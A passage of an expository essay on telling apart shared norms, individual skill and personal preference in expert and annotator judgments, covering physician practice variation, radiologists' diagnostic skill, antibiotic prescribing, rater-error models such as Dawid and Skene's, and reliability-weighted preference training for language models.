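Doctors who moved adopted the local practice quickly. All of the change came within the first year, with none over the next seven. This counts against a well-known 1993 theory by Phelps and Mooney that regions have "schools of thought" and that doctors gradually learn the local one from their colleagues. Gradual learning should produce gradual change and should affect experienced doctors less, yet doctors who moved late in their careers changed about as much as those who moved early.

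A fast change fits Bicchieri's account of norms, in which people conform because others expect it and stop when the expectation goes. Differences in equipment could explain it equally well, since a cardiologist cannot order an early catheterisation in a hospital without a laboratory for it. But when Molitor included only patients in hospitals with a laboratory, the estimates fell only slightly. Doctors who moved to less intensive hospitals also changed less than those who moved to more intensive ones, which is the opposite of what missing equipment would cause. These checks make a lack of laboratories unlikely as the main cause, but they do not cover subtler differences, such as whether a team is ready at night.

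Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, extended the method to doctors of all specialties and followed both patients and doctors who moved between 1998 and 2013. When doctors moved, the amount of care they gave per patient moved only about 40% of the way from the old region's level to the new one's. Overall, patients accounted for about half of the difference between high-use and low-use regions, doctors for at least a third, and the practice environment, such as hospital capacity and organisation, for less than 15%. About two-fifths of the doctors' share arose because some regions have more specialists, and the rest came from differences in style between doctors of the same specialty. Cardiology is unusual, and there Badinski and colleagues agree with Molitor that doctors explain little of the difference and the environment explains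 more.

Most of the apparent effect of place, measured when only patients moved, therefore comes from doctors' individual habits, which they take with them when they leave. A region can have a distinctive way of practising without any pressure to conform if its doctors have similar habits, perhaps because they trained nearby. Regional averages would suggest a local custom in either case, but a newcomer would change under pressure from colleagues and could otherwise carry on as before.

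### Asking doctors and patients about the same case

Moves show how much of a difference in care comes from doctors, but not what those doctors believe. *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (Cutler, Skinner and colleagues, 2019) used vignettes, short written descriptions of a case. Every doctor judges the same cases, so differences in their patients cannot explain differences in their answers. Primary care doctors and cardiologists rated how likely they were to recommend various treatments. Doctors counted as "cowboys" if they recommended more intensive care than guidelines suggest, and as "comforters" if they recommended palliative care for the severely ill. Medicare patients reported what care they would want, including whether they would want tests that their own doctor did not think necessary.

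Cutler and colleagues linked the answers to Medicare spending and found that patients' demand explained relatively little of the regional variation, the organisation of doctors' practices explained some, and doctors' beliefs about treatment explained the most. They associated 35% of end-of-life spending and 12% of spending on heart attack patients with beliefs that clinical evidence does not support.

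This can be consistent with the 47% that Finkelstein and colleagues attribute to patients, because their patient share includes illness as well as preferences. If corrected health measures explain 22% to 37% of the gap, only 10% to 25% is left for patients' preferences and any illness the measures miss. Patients in different regions may have fairly similar preferences and still differ in how sick they are.

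The survey findings are harder to reconcile with Molitor's result. If cardiologists mostly adopt local practice within a year of arriving, it is odd that their personal beliefs predict so much. The beliefs may themselves be local and change with the job, or cardiologists may keep their old beliefs but do what the new hospital expects. The surveys compare regions, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. What a doctor writes about an imaginary patient may also differ from what the same doctor does with a real one. Giving doctors the same vignettes before and after a move would help show whether their beliefs change.

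Finkelstein and colleagues compared the place effects with the survey answers in the 96 regions where those answers were available. Regions with large place effects had more cowboy cardiologists, but also more hospital beds per person, fewer non-profit hospitals and sicker residents. A place effect is therefore a mixture of belief, capacity and incentives. Part of it may be sensible, since a region whose residents are often ill has good reason to build hospitals and hire doctors trained in intensive treatment. Such a difference is not unwarranted variation just because it stays with the region when a patient moves away.

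### When instructions produce the agreement

For people who label data for AI systems, the instructions are often the most important part of the setting. An experimenter can assign instructions at random, so there is no need to account for why people moved from one setting to another. For *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues recruited 60 annotators in the United Kingdom and divided them into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All of them labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

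Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their personal views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a given rule. One group gave their personal feelings about each post and tried to ignore what other people might think. A second group, which had detailed guidelines to consult, judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and tried to ignore their own feelings. A control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members.

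| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The control group shows that the difference came from the detailed guidelines and that asking for an objective judgment had little effect. Its members agreed no more than people giving their own opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts.

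The labels from the other two groups rule out a clear norm about hate speech among British annotators for these posts, though someone who saw only the labels from the group with guidelines might infer one. Random assignment means all three groups should have held similar views at the start, so the extra agreement came from the document. Guidelines that drew the line elsewhere could presumably have led another 20 people to agree just as closely on different labels.

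The guidelines may have created a narrower kind of norm. Within the job, a label that breaks them is a mistake, and an annotator can accept that standard for the pay, much like Hart's salaried judge. But the standard belongs to whoever wrote the guidelines. That suits a company that wants a system to apply its own content policy, and Röttger and colleagues recommend prescriptive annotation for that purpose. It becomes a problem when a developer treats the annotators' agreement as evidence of what people think.

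People may still share a norm about hate speech despite the low agreement in the other groups. Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so the clear cases were missing. They cite a study across eight countries in which people differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but everywhere regarded support for mass murder as very harmful. Some of the disagreement may also have come from carelessness. Each annotator labelled the posts under only one set of instructions, so the experiment didn't test how consistent each annotator was, or whether those who used the guidelines would have kept following them once they were removed.

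## Radiologists and general practitioners: differences in skill and differences in preference

Detailed guidelines brought annotators close to agreement about hateful posts, which anyone could read, but a chest X-ray is harder to read. A guideline can set how certain a doctor must be before diagnosing pneumonia, but it cannot make the doctor better at recognising it. Suppose two doctors see comparable patients, and one diagnoses pneumonia in 13% of them and the other in 22%. The second doctor may worry more about sending a sick person home, which is a preference, or may be worse at telling who is sick, which is a lack of skill. Either could produce the same two diagnosis rates.

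### One curve or several

A doctor who looks at an X-ray forms an impression of how suspicious it is, and diagnoses pneumonia if the impression passes a threshold. Skill is how well these impressions separate patients with pneumonia from patients without it. The threshold depends on how the doctor weighs the two possible errors, since a lower one catches more pneumonia but also produces more false alarms. Two rates describe the result:

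true positive rate = patients with pneumonia who get the diagnosis / all patients with pneumonia

false positive rate = patients without pneumonia who get the diagnosis / all patients without pneumonia

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a doctor's true positive rate (vertical axis) and false positive rate (horizontal axis) change as the doctor's threshold for making a diagnosis moves. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the doctor diagnoses nobody, to the top right, where the doctor diagnoses everybody. A doctor who guesses has a straight diagonal line. A more skilled doctor's curve bends closer to the top left, where every sick patient gets the diagnosis and nobody else does.

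In this invented example, three doctors each see 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia.

| Doctor | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Total diagnosed | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | 69 | 31 | 60 | 129 | 69% | 7% |
| Haddad | 84 | 16 | 143 | 227 | 84% | 16% |
| Lind | 54 | 46 | 166 | 220 | 54% | 18% |

The figures are based on the assumption that each doctor's impressions of patients without pneumonia follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For patients with pneumonia, the mean is 2 for Moss and Haddad and 1 for Lind. Moss diagnoses pneumonia when an impression is above 1.5, Haddad when it is above 1.0, and Lind when it is above 0.9.

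Moss and Haddad are equally skilled and lie on the same curve. Haddad has a lower threshold, so he diagnoses more patients and misses fewer cases. Lind is less skilled and lies on a lower curve. She diagnoses 91 more patients than Moss but still misses 15 more cases. Moss could not get this result by changing his threshold, because if he lowered it to diagnose more patients, he would miss fewer cases. Lind and Haddad diagnose patients at similar rates, so someone who knew only those rates would conclude that they practise alike.

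Hospital records rarely contain the whole table. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they ever had pneumonia, so nobody can count the false alarms. Researchers can still observe the diagnosis rate and the miss rate, which is the share of all patients who go home with undiagnosed pneumonia. If patients are assigned to doctors at random, every doctor should have about the same share of sick patients. The difference between two doctors' false alarms then equals the difference in their diagnoses plus the difference in their misses. Lind makes 7 fewer diagnoses than Haddad and misses 30 more cases, so she must have raised 23 more false alarms, which makes her worse on both kinds of error. By the same calculation, Haddad raised 83 more false alarms than Moss, but he also missed fewer cases, so these two figures alone do not show which of them is more skilled.

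### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, applied this reasoning to 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which treats US military veterans. Which radiologist reads an X-ray there depends largely on when the patient arrives and who is available. Chan and colleagues checked this and found that patient characteristics that strongly predict missed pneumonia hardly predicted which radiologist read the X-ray. Small imbalances between radiologists' patients remained in the full data, but the main results also held in a group of hospitals where the imbalances were negligible.

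The researchers counted a case as missed if a patient left the emergency department without a pneumonia diagnosis and returned with one within 10 days. This measure leaves out people who recovered without treatment or sought care elsewhere, and it may include some who fell ill only after the visit. Because patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random, each radiologist should have had a similar share of such patients.

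A patient's chance of a pneumonia diagnosis was 8.9% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates and 12.3% with one at the 90th. Miss rates were 0.2% at the 10th percentile and 1.8% at the 90th. Radiologists who diagnosed more cases also missed more, whereas they would be expected to miss fewer if radiologists differed only in their thresholds. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, the miss rate was 0.7 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile than at the 10th.

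Patients who happened to get a radiologist with a high diagnosis rate were more likely to return with pneumonia. An analyst who assumed that all radiologists were equally skilled would reach the absurd conclusion that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to come back with it.

To estimate how much skill matters, Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which each radiologist has their own accuracy and their own weight for missed cases. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the radiologist's impression and the patient's underlying condition. It averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, the radiologists acted as if a missed case were 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, with weights ranging from 5.60 to 7.91. A radiologist with the average weight should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds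 1/(1 + 6.71), or about 13%.

In this model, differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. These shares depend on the model's form. The finding that skill differs is more reliable because it follows from the diagnosis and miss rates without any assumption about how radiologists weigh their errors.

Less skilled radiologists also have a reason to diagnose more. If Haddad and Lind both gave missed cases a weight of 6.71, Haddad would do best to diagnose 193 of his 1,000 patients, and would miss 20 cases. Lind would do best to diagnose 250 and would miss 42. They would weigh errors the same way but diagnose at different rates because Lind is less often sure that a patient is well. A uniform guideline that held Lind to 193 diagnoses would spare 49 people a false alarm but add 8 missed cases, which is a small net loss at the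 weight both doctors accept.

When Chan and colleagues simulated policies for the real radiologists, they also found that making everyone diagnose at the same rate could leave patients worse off, while improving accuracy brought much larger gains. Radiologists who were older or read more chest X-rays tended to be more accurate. More accurate radiologists wrote shorter reports but spent longer on them, which suggests that effort accounts for some of the skill.

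### Danish doctors and antibiotics

Urinary tract infections allow researchers to observe false alarms as well. Antibiotics help only if bacteria cause the symptoms, and a laboratory test for bacteria takes several days. The doctor has to decide before the result arrives, but the test is completed whether or not the patient got the drug. Ribers and Ullrich (2019), in *Battling Antibiotic Resistance*, used Danish records to show that a rule based partly on machine learning could cut prescriptions by 7.42% without treating fewer bacterial infections. They also found that doctors made different choices for patients with the same predicted risk.

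Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, then tried to find out why. They used 42,480 laboratory results from 194 clinics and treated each clinic as one decision-maker. An algorithm predicted each patient's risk of a bacterial infection from 1,215 variables, including age, past prescriptions and the medical history of household members. In the model, each clinic has two kinds of skill, which are how well it uses such background information and how much it learns from symptoms and rapid tests during the consultation.

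The third quantity is a preference. In the model, leaving a bacterial infection untreated until the result arrives harms the patient by α, and every prescription harms society by β because it promotes antibiotic resistance. If p is the doctor's estimate of the probability that the infection is bacterial, the expected harm is pα from waiting and β from prescribing. The doctor therefore prescribes when p is greater than β/α.

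The average ratio was 0.56, so a typical clinic prescribed when it considered a bacterial infection more than 56% likely. The standard deviation was 0.13, so many clinics had thresholds between about 43% and 69%. These thresholds are far above the radiologists' 13%, but a general practitioner who waits will have a reliable answer within days.

The laboratory results help separate the three quantities. If a clinic prescribes more often to patients who later test positive than to others with the same recorded risk, it must have learned something in the consultation. If it prescribes more often to patients with a higher recorded risk than to others with the same test result, it is using the background information. Its overall readiness to prescribe, given both kinds of skill, indicates its threshold. Ribers and Ullrich found that clinics relied much more on the consultation than on the background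 information, which about 40% showed no sign of using. Clinics with older doctors made less accurate use of the consultation, the opposite of the pattern among radiologists.

The distinction matters for policy because better information and a different preference can reduce prescribing by the same amount with different effects on patients. Ribers and Ullrich simulated three changes:

| Simulated change | All prescriptions | Prescriptions to patients without a bacterial infection | Bacterial infections treated at once |
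|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors make perfect use of the algorithm's prediction | −25.4% | −44.5% | −13.1% |
| Doctors give more weight to resistance | −25.4% | −33.1% | −20.4% |
| A rule moves prescriptions from low-risk to high-risk patients | −10.0% | −25.2% | 0% |

These estimates have not been stable. Ribers and Ullrich (2023) revised the study under the same title, using 36,972 consultations in 175 clinics. The rule reduced prescriptions by 8.9%, close to the earlier figure. But they now concluded that predictions alone would only make prescribing more accurate, and that doctors would also need incentives to achieve the desired reduction.

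The first simulation also assumed that doctors would use the prediction perfectly. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) tested how doctors respond to AI predictions by giving 372 Danish general practitioners written cases. The doctors gave their diagnostic beliefs and treatment decisions before and after seeing a test result, which the researchers presented as either an AI prediction or a urine dipstick test of the same accuracy. Doctors changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third largely ignored the AI. They were also more likely to prescribe after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Because the researchers asked about beliefs and treatment separately, they did not have to infer both from prescriptions alone.

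Danish patients register with a practice near home, so they are not randomly assigned to doctors. Ribers and Ullrich relied on predicted risk to make patients comparable, and in 2020 they tested whether each clinic had about as many positive results as the algorithm predicted. The test rejected the predictions for 34 of the 194 clinics, when about 10 rejections would be expected by chance. Some clinics' patients therefore probably differed in ways the records did not capture. The study's findings were similar without those 34 clinics, but they apply only to patients whose doctors ordered a laboratory test, often because the case was unclear.

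In another study, described by the University of Copenhagen (2024), Huang and Ullrich compare doctors on the same patients by following people whose doctor moves or retires. Patients whose new doctors prescribed more antibiotics did not get better treatment as a result.

The estimated preferences also reflect doctors' mistaken beliefs, because the model assumes that doctors know how accurate they are. A doctor who wrongly believes that nearly all urinary symptoms come from bacteria will prescribe antibiotics freely, and this may appear in the estimates as a lack of concern about resistance. Persuading that doctor to care more about resistance would not correct the mistaken belief.

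### Finding the cases where the doctor matters most

Doctors may agree about most patients and differ sharply about a few. *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance* (Lim, Ji and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding the types of case in which the decision depends most on who makes it. The method does not require a correct answer for any case, and it works even when each person has decided only a few cases.

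The method compares each decision with the average decision for similar cases. Let Y be 1 if the doctor chose a certain treatment and 0 otherwise, and let X be the recorded facts about the patient. For a region S, meaning a set of patient types, and a group of doctors G, the quantity is:

Q(S, G) = average over patients in S of (Y − E[Y | X]) × G

Here E[Y | X] is the share of similar patients who get the treatment, and G is 1 if the patient's doctor belongs to the group and 0 if not. Suppose two doctors each treat half the patients in a region, where the expected share is 30%. One uses the treatment for 50% and the other for 10%. If the group contains only the first doctor, Q is half of 0.20, or 0.10. If it contains both, their differences cancel and Q is zero. The algorithm therefore has to find the group as well as the region:

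1. Fit a model that predicts the decision from the facts of the case, without the identity of the decision-maker.
2. Subtract the prediction from each actual decision to get a residual.
3. Starting with all cases as the region, put everyone whose average residual is zero or higher into the group.
4. Fit a second model that predicts, from the facts of the case, the residuals of people in the group, with zero for everyone else.
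5. Keep a chosen fraction of cases, such as a quarter, for which the second model's predictions are highest. This is the new region.
6. Form the group again using only cases in the new region, and repeat until the region stops changing.

Smaller regions tend to give higher values of Q, so choosing the size with the highest Q would favour tiny regions. To avoid this, Lim and colleagues shuffle the decision-makers' names among the cases and rerun the algorithm many times. They then choose the size for which the real result stands out most from the shuffled ones.

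The researchers first tested the algorithm on simulated decisions about criminal cases, where they knew which types of case the decision-makers treated differently. Half of the simulated decision-makers were more inclined to predict reoffending, but only for drug possession charges or, in a second version, for minor offences by people aged 35 or younger. The algorithm still identified these types of case well with 87 decision-makers, while rival methods became less accurate as the number of decision-makers grew.

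The medical test concerned the first drug that patients receive for type 2 diabetes. Guidelines usually recommend metformin, but some doctors start with another drug. The data came from a large American health insurer and covered 3,576 patients in 176 group practices, after the researchers excluded practices with fewer than four patients. They set the region to contain a quarter of the patients, and the algorithm found two types of patient whose first drug depended most on the practice.

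The first type of patient had an eGFR, a measure of kidney function, below 71.5. Disagreement here is easy to understand, because doctors have traditionally avoided metformin in patients with poor kidney function for fear of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and guidelines for patients with an eGFR below 45 were lacking. The second type had an eGFR above 98.5 and a level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, above 0.815 mg/dL. These patients had no obvious reason to avoid metformin, yet some doctors prescribed it only 78% of the time on average. Lim and colleagues suggest that practice for this type could perhaps become more standard once someone understands why doctors choose other drugs.

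On patients the algorithm had not used, the region scored 0.092, while random sets of the same number of patients averaged 0.051. Random sets score above zero partly because some practices with few patients exceed the expected share by luck. Luck also matters more where doctors overall are almost evenly split, so it may explain some of the gap between 0.092 and 0.051. The data identify practices rather than individual doctors, so the differences could come from each practice's local customs or from the styles of the doctors who work there.

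### Judgments with no later result

All three methods need comparable cases. Chan and colleagues obtained them through near-random assignment, and Ribers and Ullrich through predicted risk. Lim and colleagues assume that the recorded facts include everything that affects both who decides a case and what that person decides. If one practice treats many patients who cannot tolerate metformin and the records omit this, the practice will seem to have an unusual preference.

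Measuring skill also requires a later outcome, such as a return to hospital or a laboratory result. Lim and colleagues do not use one, so they can show that doctors disagree about metformin but not whether those who avoid it are mistaken.

Even when there is an outcome, it settles only the factual part of a judgment. A patient's return within 10 days suggests that the radiologist missed a case of pneumonia, but it does not show how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one such miss. Nothing that later happens to the patient could show that 6.71 is the wrong number.

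Some judgments consist mostly of this kind of weighing. When candidates to become judges in Poland choose between prison and a suspended sentence, later offending can test their predictions about the offender, but not their views on how much punishment the crime deserves. If two annotators disagree about whether a chatbot should answer a grieving user bluntly or gently, a follow-up might show which answer the user liked better, but the annotators may disagree about whether the user's preference should settle the question. Statisticians can estimate raters' errors without known outcomes by assuming that each case has a right answer, but this can make a person with unusual values look like someone who makes many mistakes.

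## Anaesthetists' ratings: estimating a common answer and each rater's errors

No test can show how fit a patient is for surgery in the way a laboratory test can show whether a patient had a bacterial infection. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's errors even when nobody knows the true answers. Five anaesthetists used the same standard forms to grade the health of 45 patients before surgery on a scale from 1 to 4. One graded every form three times, several weeks apart, bringing the total to 315 grades.

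### A table of errors for each rater

The model assumes that every patient i has a true grade that nobody observes. The share of patients whose true grade is k is πₖ. Each rater j has a table of error rates, in which θⱼₖₗ is the probability that the rater gives grade l to a patient whose true grade is k. The model also assumes that errors are independent given the true grade, so if one anaesthetist misjudges a patient, the others are no more likely to make the same mistake.

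Anyone who knew the true grades could work out the error tables by counting, and anyone who knew the tables could infer the grades. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between the two tasks:

1. Start with a rough probability Tᵢₖ that patient i has true grade k, such as the share of raters who chose k.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional patients and count (the maximisation step):

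   πₖ = average of Tᵢₖ over all patients

   θⱼₖₗ = sum over patients of (Tᵢₖ × times j gave i grade l) / sum over patients of (Tᵢₖ × times j graded i)

3. Use the new tables to update the probabilities (the expectation step):

   Tᵢₖ = πₖ × product of θⱼₖₗ over all the grades l that patient i received / the same expression summed over every possible true grade

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

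The probability of the observed grades under the model never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum that is not the best solution overall.

The expectation step can overrule a majority. Suppose a patient is as likely to be fit as unfit. One anaesthetist, who is right 90% of the time, says unfit, while two who are right 60% of the time say fit. The first opinion favours unfit by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, and each of the others multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.6. The odds that the patient is unfit are therefore 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1. Six of the less accurate anaesthetists would have to say fit to outweigh the first one.

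Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the model to the original data using a Bayesian version that starts from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time. It placed 18 patients in grade 1, 21 in grade 2, five in grade 3 and one in grade 4, with almost no uncertainty for 40 of the 45. Most rating errors were off by one grade. Because only one patient was in grade 4, the error rates for that grade mostly reflect the starting assumption. When they searched only for the single best-fitting set of parameter values, as EM does, the results overstated the certainty of the grades. For one patient, the probability of belonging in grade 2 rose from 62% to 98%.

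One anaesthetist tended to grade a step higher than the others, rating 17% of grade 1 patients as 2, 31% of grade 2 patients as 3, and 21% of grade 3 patients as 4. The model treats this as error, but it looks at least as much like a personal threshold, a matter of style. The higher grading does little harm to the common answer, because the model learns that a 3 from this rater often means a 2.

The error tables can also help separate skill from preference. Pullin and colleagues fitted the model to five dentists' readings of tooth X-rays. One dentist found 91% of the decayed teeth and correctly passed 69% of the healthy ones, while another found 41% and passed 99%. Under the normal model used above for Moss and Haddad, the two dentists' impressions separate decayed from healthy teeth by about 1.8 and 2.1 standard deviations. They therefore have similar skill but very different thresholds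 for calling a tooth decayed, provided that the fitted model is right about which teeth were decayed.

### Learning who is accurate from who agrees

Agreement among raters makes it possible to estimate their accuracy without knowing the correct answers. Anthropologists face the same problem when they interview people about a culture without knowing the correct answers or which informants know most. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed cultural consensus theory, which estimates both from the informants' answers. Like Dawid and Skene, they assume one answer key and independent errors. They also assume that all questions are equally difficult.

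An informant's competence, D, is the probability of knowing an answer instead of guessing. If a question has L options, the informant gives the correct answer with probability D + (1 − D)/L. On a true-false question, someone who is right 90% of the time has a competence of 0.8, and someone who is right 60% of the time has a competence of 0.2. If informants i and j give the same answer to a share M of the questions, the correction for chance is:

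(L × M − 1)/(L − 1) = Dᵢ × Dⱼ

In the example above, the accurate anaesthetist would agree with each of the others on 58% of patients, which gives a corrected agreement of 0.16. The other two would agree with each other on 52%, which gives 0.04. These three corrected agreements determine the accurate anaesthetist's competence, since 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is 0.8. With more informants, there are more equations than unknowns, so Romney and colleagues look for the competences that fit best. They then combine the answers using the same odds calculation as before.

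The method requires at least three informants and must assume that they do better than chance, because three people who were wrong 90%, 60% and 60% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as three people who were right at those rates.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-false general-knowledge questions. Competence estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from the correct answers, and the method recovered the correct answer to 39 of the questions. The exception was a statement that the star of *Spartacus* was named Burton, which most students wrongly believed.

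### Testing for a single answer key

Any set of answers will yield a majority opinion, even if the people who gave them have no common standard, so cultural consensus theory includes a check for one. If everyone draws on the same answer key, a single number for each person explains the whole table of corrected agreements, apart from chance. The table's eigenvalues measure how much of it each successive pattern explains. The first should be several times the second, and everyone should have a positive score on the first pattern. For the students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses the common working rule that a ratio above 3 indicates one shared culture.

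Weller had asked residents of a Guatemalan town about 27 diseases. When 24 residents sorted the diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first pattern accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. Average competence was 0.82, and all 24 agreed that measles is contagious and arthritis is not. When 23 residents said which diseases need a hot remedy and which a cold one, the first two patterns accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores. To check whether the town contained two cultures, Romney and colleagues analysed the other 12 people separately, but the first two patterns still accounted for similar shares, 24% and 22%. They concluded that these residents had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies, although a majority vote would still have produced an answer for each disease.

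A group can also pass the test without sharing a norm. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment* applied it to a panel of four AI personas for each of 20 countries, and each panel answered about 310 moral dilemmas. Every panel passed, with a median ratio above 22. But the same language model produced all four personas in a panel, so their agreement may come from that model rather than from any culture in the country. People can also share an answer key that is not a norm. For example, the Guatemalans' agreement about measles does not show that they would blame a neighbour who disagreed.

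### Weighting annotators while training a language model

Chatbot developers often ask several annotators which of two answers is better and train on the majority's choice. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) replaced the majority vote with Dawid and Skene's model. Each annotator can prefer answer A, prefer answer B or call a tie, and the EM algorithm estimates the true preference and each annotator's error table. An annotator's reliability is their probability of giving the correct label, averaged over the three possible true preferences.

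The method drops comparisons that the model considers ties. For the rest, let P be the share of the vote for answer A, counting only annotators who chose a side and weighting them by their reliability. The strength of agreement, s, and the weight of the comparison in training are:

s = 1 + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

The constant λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. If five equally reliable annotators all agree, s is 1, and if they split three to two, s is 0.03. With λ at 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.51, so the split vote still affects training more than half as much as the unanimous one.

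Huang and colleagues added these weights to several training methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. They used MultiPref, which contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and the part of HelpSteer2 that records disagreement, which contains 11,824. The table shows the percentage of answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on MultiPref, that an AI judge preferred to those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for answer length.

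| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None on these preferences | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| DPO on majority votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the comparisons annotators were least sure of | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| DPO on labels from the reliability model | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| The same, with weights for agreement | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Across two language models, three training methods and both datasets, 32 of 36 scores rose and four fell. Fifteen of the rises were statistically significant. The largest rise on Arena-Hard was a partial recovery. Training Llama on HelpSteer2 with a method called SimPO had cut its score from 36.9% to 6.1%, and the new method raised it to 26.1%.

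Part of the gain may come from removing contested comparisons rather than from better knowledge of the annotators. The reliability model labelled 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under the ordinary vote, so it removed many contested cases. Simply leaving out the comparisons that annotators felt least sure about produced about half the gain on Arena-Hard. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each of six positions in the list of annotations as one person. A "reliability" there may therefore describe a mixture of people.

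They write that the estimated preference is a statistical summary and is not meant to force one objectively correct answer. But the calculation gives less weight to an annotator who consistently prefers brief answers if most others prefer long ones. Low reliability can also mean that an annotator is inconsistent or has labelled too few comparisons. A higher score from an AI judge does not show which of these explanations is right.

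### A minority with its own custom

Suppose 20 anaesthetists judge the same 100 patients as fit or unfit. Sixteen trained at one hospital and four at another, which has a different custom for patients with sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing. The two customs give opposite answers for 20 of the patients. Each anaesthetist correctly applies the custom they learned 90% of the time.

The estimated common answer will follow the sixteen. Each of the four agrees with it on 90% of the 80 undisputed patients and 10% of the 20 disputed ones, or 74% overall. A careless anaesthetist who made random mistakes about 26 patients would get the same score. The four then lose influence even over the 80 patients about whom the hospitals agree. Their actual accuracy there justifies odds of 9 to 1 that each of their opinions is correct, but a score of 74% implies odds of less than 3 to 1.

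The eigenvalue test would not reveal the problem. Ignoring chance variation, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second in this example is about 7.6, far above the threshold of 3. The test works best when the groups are of similar size or disagree about most questions, and a small group with a few distinctive rules can easily go undetected. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for handling disagreement among annotators, makes the underlying point that a model with one hidden label per item treats disagreement as unreliability.

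One remedy is to estimate a separate answer key for each group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does this with a model in which annotators either give their group's answer or label carelessly. If the model estimated a key for each hospital, the 80 patients on whom the keys agree would show the common standard, and the other 20 would show local customs.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated labels from 150 annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority group. Each of the 500 items received five labels. As the two groups disagreed about more items, Dawid and Skene's model became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of the answers of both groups. NUTMEG's estimates of competence correlated at 0.81 with the simulated annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used relative of Dawid and Skene's model.

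Recovering a small group's answers takes more labels per item. With five labels per item, NUTMEG recovered a minority's answers with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of the annotators, but it needed more than 15 when the minority made up 10%. In a test with real annotators, separating them by characteristics such as age and gender improved predictions of how each group would rate politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Divisions over offensiveness may not follow those characteristics.

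The researcher therefore has to know which groups matter. For the anaesthetists, the records would have to include where each person trained. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) instead extends cultural consensus theory to infer the groups from the answers, without fixing their number in advance. Community Notes places raters along a scale of viewpoints. Giving each group its own answer key can recreate the original problem within a group. NUTMEG allows only one correct answer per group, so it treats a dissenter within the minority as careless.

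### Errors that people share

Separate keys do not correct for shared mistakes. The students who thought Burton starred in *Spartacus* did not make independent errors, and more students with the same misconception would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. Likewise, if the anaesthetist who graded every form three times always overestimated the health of a certain kind of patient, the model would count one mistaken opinion as three pieces of evidence.

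Shared errors are a particular concern when AI models act as judges, because the models often learn from the same data. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that n equally accurate judges are worth if their errors have an average correlation of r:

effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the result is about two effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found roughly this loss in a panel of AI judges. The best single judge outperformed the panel, and established ways of combining the votes did not close the gap.

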